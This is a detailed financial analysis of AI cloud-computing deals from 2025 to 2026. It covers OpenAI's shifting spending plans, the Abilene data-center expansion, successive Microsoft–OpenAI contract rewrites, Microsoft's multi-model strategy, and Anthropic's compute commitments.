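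Those agreements cover 26 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for each gigawatt costs $30 billion, so the chips would cost $780 billion, almost exactly the missing amount. The match may be a coincidence, and Altman's figure of 30 gigawatts suggests that he calculated the total from capacity instead. But if OpenAI did add the cost of these chips, it counted some of them twice, because the rent it pays Oracle already covers the Nvidia chips in Oracle's buildings.

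By either method, more than half of the $1.4 trillion rested on promises that OpenAI could let lapse or scale back. Even the firmer part combines a maximum of $22.4 billion for CoreWeave with a minimum of $38 billion for Amazon, so a total that includes both is neither the most nor the least that OpenAI might pay. The deals also cover different periods, with the Broadcom plan ending in 2029 and the first Amazon contract running to late 2032.

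Even so, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) paraphrased OpenAI as saying it had "committed to spend" the whole amount. Taken literally, that would have meant OpenAI had to find an average of $175 billion a year or default. The agreements it had actually signed were for less, but were still large enough to raise the worry that it might default.

### What OpenAI earned and spent in 2025

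OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to accounts obtained by the Financial Times and summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It beat its revenue target but still spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Part of that spending went to Microsoft, as OpenAI's main cloud supplier and through its share of OpenAI's revenue.

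OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a higher figure for the same year, saying that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion, up from about $6 billion a year earlier. Annualized revenue is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If it rose steadily from $6 billion to $20 billion, a company would take in about $13 billion over the year, so the two figures are consistent.

OpenAI's $610 billion of cloud contracts is 47 times its 2025 revenue, but about 30 times its annualized revenue at the end of that year. OpenAI may still be able to pay, since the contracts last for years and its revenue was more than doubling annually, but it would need much more revenue growth to do so. The revenue it expected for 2026, about $36 billion, would cover only seven months of an average year's payments to Oracle.

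By the spring, some observers doubted that the growth would come. OpenAI had reportedly missed an internal target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI beat its revenue target the same year. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that most of its revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The number of weekly ChatGPT users, many of whom don't pay, is a fairly poor measure of that part of the business.

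### February 2026, when the plan became $600 billion

On 20 February 2026, Ghaffary reported in Bloomberg that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 and forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. The company was then raising more than $100 billion, so it had good reason to show investors a credible plan.

Most of the apparent cut came from a change in dates. The $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to about 2033, and the $600 billion covers about five. If OpenAI had meant to spend the larger sum evenly, it would have spent $875 billion in the first five years. On that assumption, the real reduction was $275 billion, about a third of the $800 billion difference between the two totals. The reduction would have been smaller if OpenAI had planned to spend more in the later years, as a growing company normally would.

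OpenAI did not have to break a signed contract to reach the lower figure. The following table assumes that OpenAI pays for each contract in equal yearly amounts. Microsoft and OpenAI gave no end date for the Azure commitment, so the table puts all of it before 2031, the case that requires the most spending by then.

| Contract | Average per year | Due by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, $300 billion over five years from 2027 | $60 billion | $240 billion |
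| Microsoft, $250 billion, no announced end date | Unknown | Up to $250 billion |
| Amazon, $100 billion over eight years from 2026 | $12.5 billion | $60 billion |
| Amazon, $38 billion over seven years from late 2025 | $5.4 billion | $28 billion |
| CoreWeave, up to $22.4 billion | Unknown | Up to $22 billion |
| Total | | Up to $600 billion |

The total matches the new plan, but payments will probably start low and rise as suppliers finish their buildings. That would push some of the money past 2030 and leave room for other spending. OpenAI could honour all of its signed cloud contracts within $600 billion, but it could not also buy 26 gigawatts of chips separately. The simplest reading of the February reset is that OpenAI kept its signed contracts and stopped counting most of the deals it had not signed.

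### The expansion that lapsed at Abilene

Two weeks later, the same distinction determined what happened in Abilene, where the developer Crusoe is building eight data centers for Oracle and OpenAI on a 1,000-acre campus with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The campus was the Stargate venture's first site. When OpenAI announced further Stargate sites in September 2025, it included "an additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the campus.

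On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the Texas data center expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center*, 2026). The same day, a source told Reuters that OpenAI would get the 600 megawatts at another campus and that the 4.5-gigawatt plan remained on track (Babu and Singh, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

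Other reports added two causes. Winter weather had disrupted liquid cooling at Abilene and shut down several buildings for days. The Information thought the "real reason" was that the expansion site would have no power for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling its Vera Rubin systems. Tom's Hardware, which collected these accounts, says Rubin's cost per unit of AI output is about ten times lower than that of the Blackwell chips already at Abilene. It argues that OpenAI would have been paying for hardware that would be a generation out of date before the buildings opened.

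Newer chips alone don't explain the decision to leave Abilene, because a building that gets its power in 2027 can hold chips made in 2027. Oracle has since chosen Vera Rubin systems for its Shackelford campus. Newer chips would be a reason to leave only if the Abilene lease came with Blackwell chips, or if another site could run the new ones sooner. In the second case, the late power supply would explain the decision, and so would financing, since a lender has less reason to finance a building that will stand idle. The cooling failure is the least convincing explanation, because OpenAI kept the eight buildings on the campus where it happened.

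OpenAI's explanation is compatible with most of this. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He said it had more than half a dozen sites under development in the United States (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

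Oracle responded more angrily on 9 March, calling the reports "false and incorrect" and saying that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep". It also said that two buildings were fully operational and that it had completed the leasing for the 4.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware points out that Oracle did not address the claim that the companies had dropped the expansion lease. A Bloomberg reporter then repeated that claim and added that the larger agreement was still on track. Shareholders had already sued Oracle over what it disclosed about the construction program, which may be why it responded.

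Oracle wrote the next day that Abilene "remains on schedule" and that any claim of delay was inaccurate. At the time, Tom's Hardware gave mid-2026 as the completion date for the last six buildings, but later that month the Associated Press gave the end of the year. In late November Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", which fits the Associated Press's date but not mid-2026.

Crusoe, meanwhile, needed a new tenant. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, so that AMD's chips would not end up there. Meta declined to comment. On 27 March Crusoe announced that Microsoft would be the tenant, taking about 900 megawatts, 50% more than OpenAI had turned down. Crusoe would build two more data centers for Microsoft and, to deal with the shortage of power, a 900-megawatt power plant next door. The wider site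 would then have ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts.

OpenAI could drop the 600 megawatts because nobody had finalized the lease. At the average price in the Oracle contract, that capacity would have cost it about $40 billion over five years. The companies' signed agreement for 4.5 gigawatts remained in place. However, OpenAI still wanted the capacity and only preferred to have it somewhere else, so it remains unknown how firmly the contract would hold if OpenAI wanted less computing altogether.

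Abilene also shows that a supplier can find another customer for a very large site. Crusoe had a new one within three weeks of the first report, and that customer wanted more than the old one. But Crusoe was looking in March 2026, during the chip shortage, and with Nvidia's help. If a developer gave up a site during a glut, its supplier would be in a much worse position.

### July 2026, when the plan grew again

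The $600 billion plan lasted about five months. In July OpenAI prepared a presentation for a new computing deal, and the Financial Times reported its contents in September. The presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, which is 43% more than the February figure. Stan notes that some of the increase may come from a difference in definitions, because OpenAI had described the February figure as compute alone.

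At $171 billion a year, the July plan is almost back to the average pace of the original $1.4 trillion. OpenAI also raised its forecast of 2030 revenue from $280 billion to $350 billion. It expected to pay out $278 billion more than it took in over the five years (negative free cash flow). That was down from the $305 billion it forecast in May, although its forecast spending was higher than in February.

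Stan's explanation is that partners pay for much of the construction. OpenAI then repays them through rent, partly after 2030. The revenue forecast matters at least as much. Suppose revenue grows at a constant annual rate from about $36 billion in 2026 to either the July or the February forecast for 2030.

| Year | Revenue if 2030 reaches $350 billion | Revenue if 2030 reaches $280 billion |
|---|---|---|
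| 2026 | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| 2027 | $64 billion | $60 billion |
| 2028 | $112 billion | $100 billion |
| 2029 | $198 billion | $168 billion |
| 2030 | $350 billion | $280 billion |
| Total | $760 billion | $644 billion |

In the higher case, five years of revenue would fall $96 billion short of the $856 billion. If OpenAI paid the full $856 billion in cash by 2030, the forecast would leave $182 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. The plan is therefore internally consistent, provided that revenue rises nearly tenfold in four years. In the lower case, OpenAI would need another $116 billion, or $394 billion in all, unless it cut costs. It could save some on inference it no longer had to supply, but not on capacity it had promised to pay for.

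Revenue has grown this fast so far, since $36 billion in 2026 would be nearly three times the 2025 figure. To match the table, revenue would then have to grow about 77% a year to reach $350 billion, or about 67% a year to reach $280 billion. That difference of ten percentage points is well within the error of any five-year forecast, but it changes total revenue from 2027 to 2030 by $116 billion.

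### Late 2026, as the Oracle contract begins

The Oracle contract is the first large test of the plan, because its payments are due to begin in 2027. On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It also said that OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model at Abilene. At Shackelford, the next campus of about a gigawatt, Oracle said it had all its permits and expected to hand over the first Vera Rubin racks within weeks.

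Oracle published the statement one minute after US stock markets closed. It dismissed in advance "any media reports" to the contrary but named none. Its shares rose by as much as 3.3% in later trading (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The company had just raised $20 billion in debt and equity. Its funding also includes credit from suppliers, and it described further talks with them as optional.

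The statement answers the doubt about whether Oracle can afford to build, but not the other main doubt about the contract, whether OpenAI can afford to pay. OpenAI's payments probably follow delivery, since suppliers such as CoreWeave often start charging when they deliver. The racks at Shackelford were only arriving at the end of 2026, so payments would be lower in 2027 and higher later, when OpenAI expects to have more revenue. If OpenAI instead owed an even $60 billion each year, the 2027 bill would take almost all of the $64 billion that the higher path in the table gives for that year.

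Until then OpenAI needs money from investors, and raising it has been harder than the company expected. OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). A confidential filing lets the regulator examine a company's accounts before the public sees them, so investors still rely on leaks and press estimates of what OpenAI owes. That month, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) estimated that OpenAI owes $665 billion, which is much closer to the sum of the signed contracts than to $1.4 trillion.

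OpenAI had earlier expected to list in 2026. In August, Friar told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise private money. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had not completed even the smaller round. The $1.25 trillion valuation suggests that investors have not given up on OpenAI, but $20 billion would cover only four months of the Oracle contract at its average annual rate.

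## October 2025 to autumn 2026, how Microsoft became a host for several developers

Microsoft began working with more AI developers as OpenAI took on more suppliers. The two companies rewrote their contract in October 2025 and again in April 2026, each time leaving both freer to work with the other's competitors. Between those revisions, Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic and began selling Claude alongside OpenAI's models. OpenAI still brought in most of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June 2026, so the change was much clearer in Microsoft's contracts and products than in its accounts.

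### October 2025, when Microsoft gave up first refusal

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft and said Microsoft supported turning OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, instead of the 32.5% it would have held without OpenAI's latest funding rounds. OpenAI (2025) valued the stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company and a paper gain for Microsoft of roughly ten times its investment.

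OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new capacity. At the average price in OpenAI's contract with Oracle, $250 billion would rent about 3.8 gigawatts for five years. The companies did not announce how long OpenAI has to spend the money or what it owes if it spends less.

Microsoft gave up less than it seems, because it was already short of the capacity it needed to use its right to supply OpenAI first. OpenAI lost some flexibility because it couldn't spend the $250 billion elsewhere, but it could now place its other orders with any provider.

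The agreement also changed what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI. Under the old contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The new agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

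Nadella told investors on a call the next day that he did not expect AGI, as the contract defines it, "anytime soon" (Microsoft (2025)). If he was right, OpenAI gave up little by accepting the panel. But the first question he got was whether something like AGI could undermine Microsoft's position, so the protection was worth having even if Microsoft never used it.

Each company also became freer to compete with the other. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology, it had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI could develop products with other companies and release some models for anyone to download. It could sell its API to US national security customers on any cloud, but for everyone else the API still had to run on Azure. That restriction soon hindered a deal with Amazon.

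### How Amazon's deal led to a second rewrite

In February 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with Amazon that Windows Central puts at $50 billion. That figure is probably Amazon's investment in OpenAI, since OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon cloud contract in the same month.

Amazon and OpenAI also planned to work together on products. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the Amazon deal changed none of the terms between them. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, and any stateless calls to OpenAI's models resulting from the work with Amazon would run there.

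A stateless API stores nothing between requests, so each request must contain everything the model needs. A stateful service does store information between requests, which is useful for an agent that works on one task for hours. The October announcement had reserved API products for Azure without distinguishing between the two. The February wording was narrower and seemed to leave OpenAI and Amazon free to build a stateful service on Amazon's cloud.

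An agent works by calling a model repeatedly, and the joint statement did not settle whether each of those calls counted as stateless. If they did, an Amazon customer would be buying a service that did most of its computing in Microsoft's data centers. If not, Azure's exclusivity would cover a shrinking part of the market as customers moved to agents.

Two months later the companies removed the restriction. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could sell all its products on any cloud. The evidence that Amazon's deal caused this is circumstantial but fairly strong. The amendment removed the term that had restricted OpenAI's sales to Amazon's customers, and in a memo that leaked the week before, OpenAI described demand since the Amazon agreement as "frankly staggering". Publicly, OpenAI cited only the rapid pace of innovation.

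| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new capacity | Microsoft has first refusal | Any supplier | Any supplier, with Microsoft as primary cloud partner |
| Microsoft's licence | To 2030 | To 2032, exclusive until AGI or 2030 | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI or 2030, with an exception for US national security | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
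| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | To 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Yes | Yes | None |

Microsoft lost its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. In exchange, it stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, called the predictability of those payments "a real positive" (Microsoft (2026)). OpenAI gained access to the customers of every cloud, and its total payments were capped at an amount neither company disclosed.

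A simplified example shows why Microsoft might accept this. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use OpenAI's models, the computing costs $50, and each company passes 20% of its revenue to the other. The percentages are invented because the companies keep the real ones secret.

| Where the customer buys | Microsoft's profit under the old terms | Microsoft's profit under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | $30, after paying OpenAI $20 | $50 |
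| OpenAI, using Amazon's cloud | Not available | $20 from OpenAI, until OpenAI reaches the cap |

On these numbers, Microsoft would gain unless more than two-thirds of its customers left for Amazon. Once OpenAI reached the cap, Microsoft would earn nothing from customers who had left, and the break-even point would fall to 40%. Microsoft would do better if OpenAI won customers on Amazon who would never have used Azure, or if Microsoft could sell the freed computing to someone else. Such a sale was likely because Azure was short of capacity.

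### Anthropic becomes a customer and a supplier

In November 2025, a month after Microsoft first rewrote its agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, and Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. Microsoft's share of the investment was $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. Anthropic's commitment was six times that amount, whereas its first commitment to Amazon had equaled Amazon's investment. At least $25 billion of the Azure money has to come from customers or other investors. Some may come from Nvidia, which benefits when Azure buys more of its chips.

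Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June 2026, at least 64% of the amount it had invested. That added 33 cents to earnings of $4.81 a share, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). The gain reflects the value of Anthropic's shares, so it is not evidence of demand for Azure.

The deal also brought Claude to Foundry, Microsoft's model platform, which already offered models from developers other than OpenAI. In October 2025 it had more than 11,000 models, including Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. Claude was still an important addition, because most of those models matter little to a company that wants one of the few best.

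Microsoft (2026) told investors that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry by January 2026, and the number had doubled by April. The April figure was only 3% or 4% of Foundry's customers, who numbered 80,000 in October 2025 and 100,000 in July 2026. More than 10,000 had used at least two models of any kind. In the spring of 2026, most customers could use models from several developers but did not. Microsoft reported in July that the number building with several developers' models had grown fivefold since the start of the year.

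Microsoft also put Claude into Copilot, its family of AI assistants for office work, programming and other jobs. By January, Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports, could use either Claude or OpenAI's models. By April, Copilot's chat offered several models by default and could choose between them automatically. Nadella described using Anthropic's Opus to build a spreadsheet and OpenAI's Codex to check it. Microsoft's GitHub had already introduced a single place for programmers to manage agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on 28 October 2025, the day of the new OpenAI agreement.

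### Why Microsoft turned some business away

On the October 2025 call, an analyst asked Nadella about talk that another, unnamed cloud company had taken business that was "rightfully Microsoft's". Oracle had signed its $300 billion contract with OpenAI that July. Nadella replied that Microsoft wanted a "fungible" fleet, meaning data centers that can do any kind of work for any customer. He said he would refuse demand that was too concentrated in one customer, one place or one type of hardware. Each time Microsoft refused such a contract, he said, "the day after, I feel better".

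He gave two financial reasons. The first was that a customer renting only AI chips doesn't also pay for storage, databases and general computing, as an ordinary business does. The second was that Microsoft needs the same chips for research and for its own software, which earns a different margin.

A shared fleet can also do more work with the same equipment, because customers in different places and industries need computing at different times. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) lists this among the cloud's economies of scale. Suppose two customers each need 100 megawatts for half the day and 40 for the other half, with their busy periods at opposite times. In separate buildings they would need 200 megawatts and use 70% of it on average, while together they would need only 140 megawatts and use all of it.

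This works better for inference than for training, because a developer that trains models around the clock has no quiet period to share and may need many thousands of chips in one place. For both workloads, flexibility also reduces the supplier's hold-up problem, since a developer that threatens to leave has less bargaining power if other customers can move into the building it uses.

Microsoft's record is less consistent than Nadella's account. The day before he spoke, Microsoft had announced one of the industry's largest contracts with a single customer, and OpenAI soon accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog. He contrasted Microsoft's approach with building one "mega scale" site, but on the same call he promoted Fairwater, a Wisconsin data center that he said would grow to two gigawatts. Five months later, Microsoft took the 900 megawatts at Abilene.

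Microsoft may also have refused some contracts because it had nowhere to put the chips. Hood said on the same call that the company had for years been short of space and power more than chips. Both explanations may be true, since a company with limited space has good reason to keep it for the most profitable work.

By October 2026 Nadella was discussing the matter more in terms of price. According to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026), he said that having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" was not a business, but that Microsoft was still open to large deals if the price was right. Microsoft signed one large Azure commitment that quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call. Microsoft therefore seems to see relying on a few large customers as a risk it will take if they pay enough.

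### Model choice, and Microsoft's own models and chips

Microsoft tells customers that no one should depend on a single model. In July 2026 Nadella said that Microsoft separates the model from the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory (Microsoft, 2026). A company that keeps its data and work history in the harness can switch models without starting again. It can use an expensive model for hard tasks and a cheap one for easy tasks, and switch to a substitute if a developer has an outage or raises its prices.

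The same design reduces Microsoft's own dependence on OpenAI. In the quarter to September 2026, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task. Nadella said this makes the models compete for every prompt. It also lets Microsoft move work between developers without asking customers to change anything.

Some of that work goes to Microsoft's own models, which it calls MAI. It announced more than a dozen in the quarter to June 2026, including its first reasoning model. Microsoft said one matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost, and others cut chip costs by 89% in a customer-service product and by up to 84% for images in PowerPoint. Microsoft chose the tasks and reported the figures itself, and common tasks are where a small model is most likely to match a larger one. Microsoft aims to approach the leading models' abilities within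 three to six months of their release, so it will still need OpenAI or Anthropic for the hardest work.

Microsoft has taken a similar approach to chips. It started using its own, Maia 200, in January 2026 and says the chip gives 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its fleet. By July, Maia 200 was running both OpenAI's models and MAI models. Microsoft still buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Nadella said he did not want to be locked into any one design.

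Microsoft has a conflict of interest in choosing which model Copilot uses. It pays only for computing and its own development when Copilot uses an MAI model, and it pays no royalty on OpenAI's models through 2032, but it presumably has to pay Anthropic for Claude. Microsoft therefore has a reason to favor MAI and OpenAI models when the results are close, and a customer using the automatic mode would find such a preference hard to detect.

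Microsoft has already applied that reasoning to its own engineers. Jay Parikh, who runs its core AI engineering group, told staff in the summer of 2026 to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot. He said that using OpenAI more "helps us get greater value from our token investment", according to The Next Web. That is sensible cost control inside Microsoft, but the cheapest model for Microsoft isn't always the best one for a customer.

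### Where the money comes from

Microsoft earns money in more than one way from each developer it hosts. It rents computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, sells their models to other companies, and builds those models into its own software. It also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from sales OpenAI makes through other clouds.

| Source of revenue | Who pays | Microsoft's main costs | Scale |
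|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computing | Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Chips, buildings and power | Much of the $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 |
| Selling models through Foundry | Companies building their own AI software | Computing, and the developer's charge where there is one | More than 120,000 customers in autumn 2026, with revenue more than tripling in a year |
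| Microsoft's own software | Employers and individual users | Computing, models and software development | More than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue share | OpenAI | None directly | Included in the $24.1 billion |

Microsoft's own software is the part customers would find hardest to buy elsewhere, because it works with the emails, documents and meetings they already keep with Microsoft. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot grew from 15 million in January 2026 to more than 30 million in July. But a fixed price per seat is risky when heavier use raises inference costs. Growing use of GitHub Copilot had been reducing Microsoft's margins, which improved after the company started charging for usage in June. In July Microsoft added usage charges to Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer office tasks.

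### OpenAI still brought in about 70% of AI revenue

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, according to its annual report as quoted in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Bloomberg estimated that this was more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, and probably about 70%.

The estimate depends on a total that Microsoft did not publish. In the quarter to March 2026, its AI business was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier. If it grew steadily at that pace, its revenue in the four quarters to June would have been about $6.2 billion, $7.6 billion, $9.3 billion and $11.3 billion, or roughly $34 billion in total. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70% of that. If growth had instead stopped after March, the share would be 75%, so the result does not depend much on growth in the last quarter.

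A bigger uncertainty is whether all of the $24.1 billion belongs in the AI total. OpenAI also buys ordinary computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft has not said how it classifies the revenue share. If $4 billion fell outside the AI business, OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue would drop to 59%. Under any of these assumptions, everything else Microsoft counts as AI, including Copilot and what it earned from Anthropic, brought in only about $8 billion to $14 billion.

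Microsoft prefers to compare frontier developers' spending with its total cloud revenue. Hood said that nearly 90% of that year's $214 billion came from other customers. The Next Web puts OpenAI at about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. These figures show that Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, but not that its AI business has become more diverse. OpenAI's $24.1 billion is about 11% of cloud revenue, so if Hood's "nearly 90%" means at least 88%, all the other frontier developers together paid Microsoft less than $2 billion.

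Whether the revenue is good business depends on what OpenAI is paying for. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Bloomberg he would be happier if more of it came from services rather than from the benefits of Microsoft's investment. Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, argues that much of Microsoft's AI growth comes from OpenAI's spending on computing, and that Microsoft would be left with empty data centers if OpenAI failed.

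Microsoft's own investment accounts for little of what OpenAI paid or owed it. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid OpenAI a total of $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. OpenAI paid or owed Microsoft twice that in a single year, so most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. CentrumXP also reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of the year. That equals three months of Microsoft's average revenue from OpenAI, or less if the bill was still rising, so the debt does not suggest that OpenAI had stopped paying.

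It may be too early to conclude, as The Next Web does, that Microsoft's effort to spread its risk has not worked. Anthropic signed with Azure only in November 2025, seven months before the fiscal year ended, and by autumn 2026 Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year. However, OpenAI's payments will also have to rise unless its contract is unusually long, because at $24.1 billion a year it would need more than ten years to spend its additional $250 billion. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI may therefore increase before it declines.

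The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* links this dependence to what Microsoft tells its customers. The company has recently praised open models, which anyone can download, and warned about a few developers capturing the value of whole industries. Foundry's revenue from open models had grown tenfold by October 2026, but Microsoft did not give the starting figure.

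### Who waits when Azure runs short

Microsoft was short of capacity throughout the period. Hood said that new chips went first to Copilot and Microsoft's other software, then to its researchers and product teams. Azure customers got "the remainder", as she put it in January 2026. She told investors that the company's Azure forecast reflected how much capacity it had decided to give Azure more than it reflected demand.

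Hood also said that Azure's revenue, which grew 39% in the quarter to December 2025, would have grown more than 40% if Azure had received all the AI chips Microsoft had installed since July. Azure passed $100 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026 after growing 41%, so each extra percentage point was worth roughly $180 million a quarter. Because Hood gave only a minimum, the lost revenue could have been several times larger.

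A developer with a contract for specific capacity is probably safe from this, since Microsoft would otherwise be in breach. A company that uses Foundry without reserving capacity is in a weaker position, especially if its product competes with Copilot.

Nadella's defense was that Microsoft should not maximize just one of its businesses. A new Copilot subscriber might be worth more over the years than renting out the same chips today, and giving chips to researchers might improve every product. This is a reasonable way to run Microsoft, but it confirms that a developer renting from a hyperscaler competes for chips with the hyperscaler's own products and researchers.

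Microsoft also responded by increasing its capacity. It added about a gigawatt in each of the three quarters to June 2026, and between January and July it quadrupled the Copilot work its existing chips could handle. In the quarter to September it gave customers more of the new capacity. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, the first quarterly figure Microsoft had published for Azure, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*.

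The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. In October 2025 Hood expected it to continue until at least June 2026, and by April 2026 she expected it to last through the year. In October 2026 demand still exceeded supply. Like its own customers, Microsoft also rents AI chips from other companies, and some of that capacity was delayed from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

### Amazon and Google do much the same

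Amazon and Google also sell models from developers that compete with them, and both have invested in those developers. Claude is available on all three companies' platforms. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell on all three as well.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers it has backed | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic and, reportedly, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Its own models | MAI, which aim to follow the leaders by a few months | Nova | Gemini, among the leading models |
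| Its own AI chips | Maia | Trainium and Inferentia | TPUs |
| Main advantage over the other two | Royalty-free use of OpenAI's models to 2032, and its office software | Anthropic's early agreement to train on its chips | A leading model and mature chips of its own |

Google needs other developers least, because it can put Gemini in its own products. Hosting Claude brings it revenue and a use for its TPUs, but Claude also competes with Gemini for customers. Amazon relies more on hardware, because its Trainium chips help keep Anthropic on its cloud without an exclusive contract.

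Microsoft is the only one of the three with free use of another company's leading models. If OpenAI's models stay among the best, Microsoft can keep improving Copilot until 2032 while paying only for the computing. If they fall behind, the licence loses much of its value, and the MAI models and the investment in Anthropic become more important.

As the same models spread across clouds, customers choose a cloud more on the basis of price, available capacity and where they already keep their data. Developers can reach more customers, but each new cloud needs enough chips to serve them. OpenAI's right to sell through Amazon would be of little use without Amazon's computers, and OpenAI has promised to pay Amazon at least $138 billion to use them.

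## April to November 2026, what Anthropic's contracts require

Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to tell investors what it owed before it listed its shares in November 2026. It has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses their computers. It also rents capacity from SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can begin terminating that agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic put its obligations across all purchases and leases at $900.9 billion on 10 November.

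### The deals of spring 2026

Most of these obligations were less than a year old. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had purchase commitments of $54.6 billion and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By the end of June 2026 the figures were $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, and Cowork, its office agent, had surprised the company, as The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* explains.

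Anthropic signed a hosting agreement with Google in March. On 6 April it announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPUs, which Broadcom helps Google develop. The announcement included no dollar figure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Amazon deal followed two weeks later, for more than $100 billion and up to five gigawatts.

The third supplier, SpaceX, was also a competitor because it had acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. The acquisition included the Colossus data centers in Memphis. In May Anthropic agreed to rent more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and then extended the deal to Colossus 2, Verdict reported. Elon Musk said he could lease out the first site because his company had already moved its training to the second. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the deal as a sign that Grok would stop competing with the leading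 models, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

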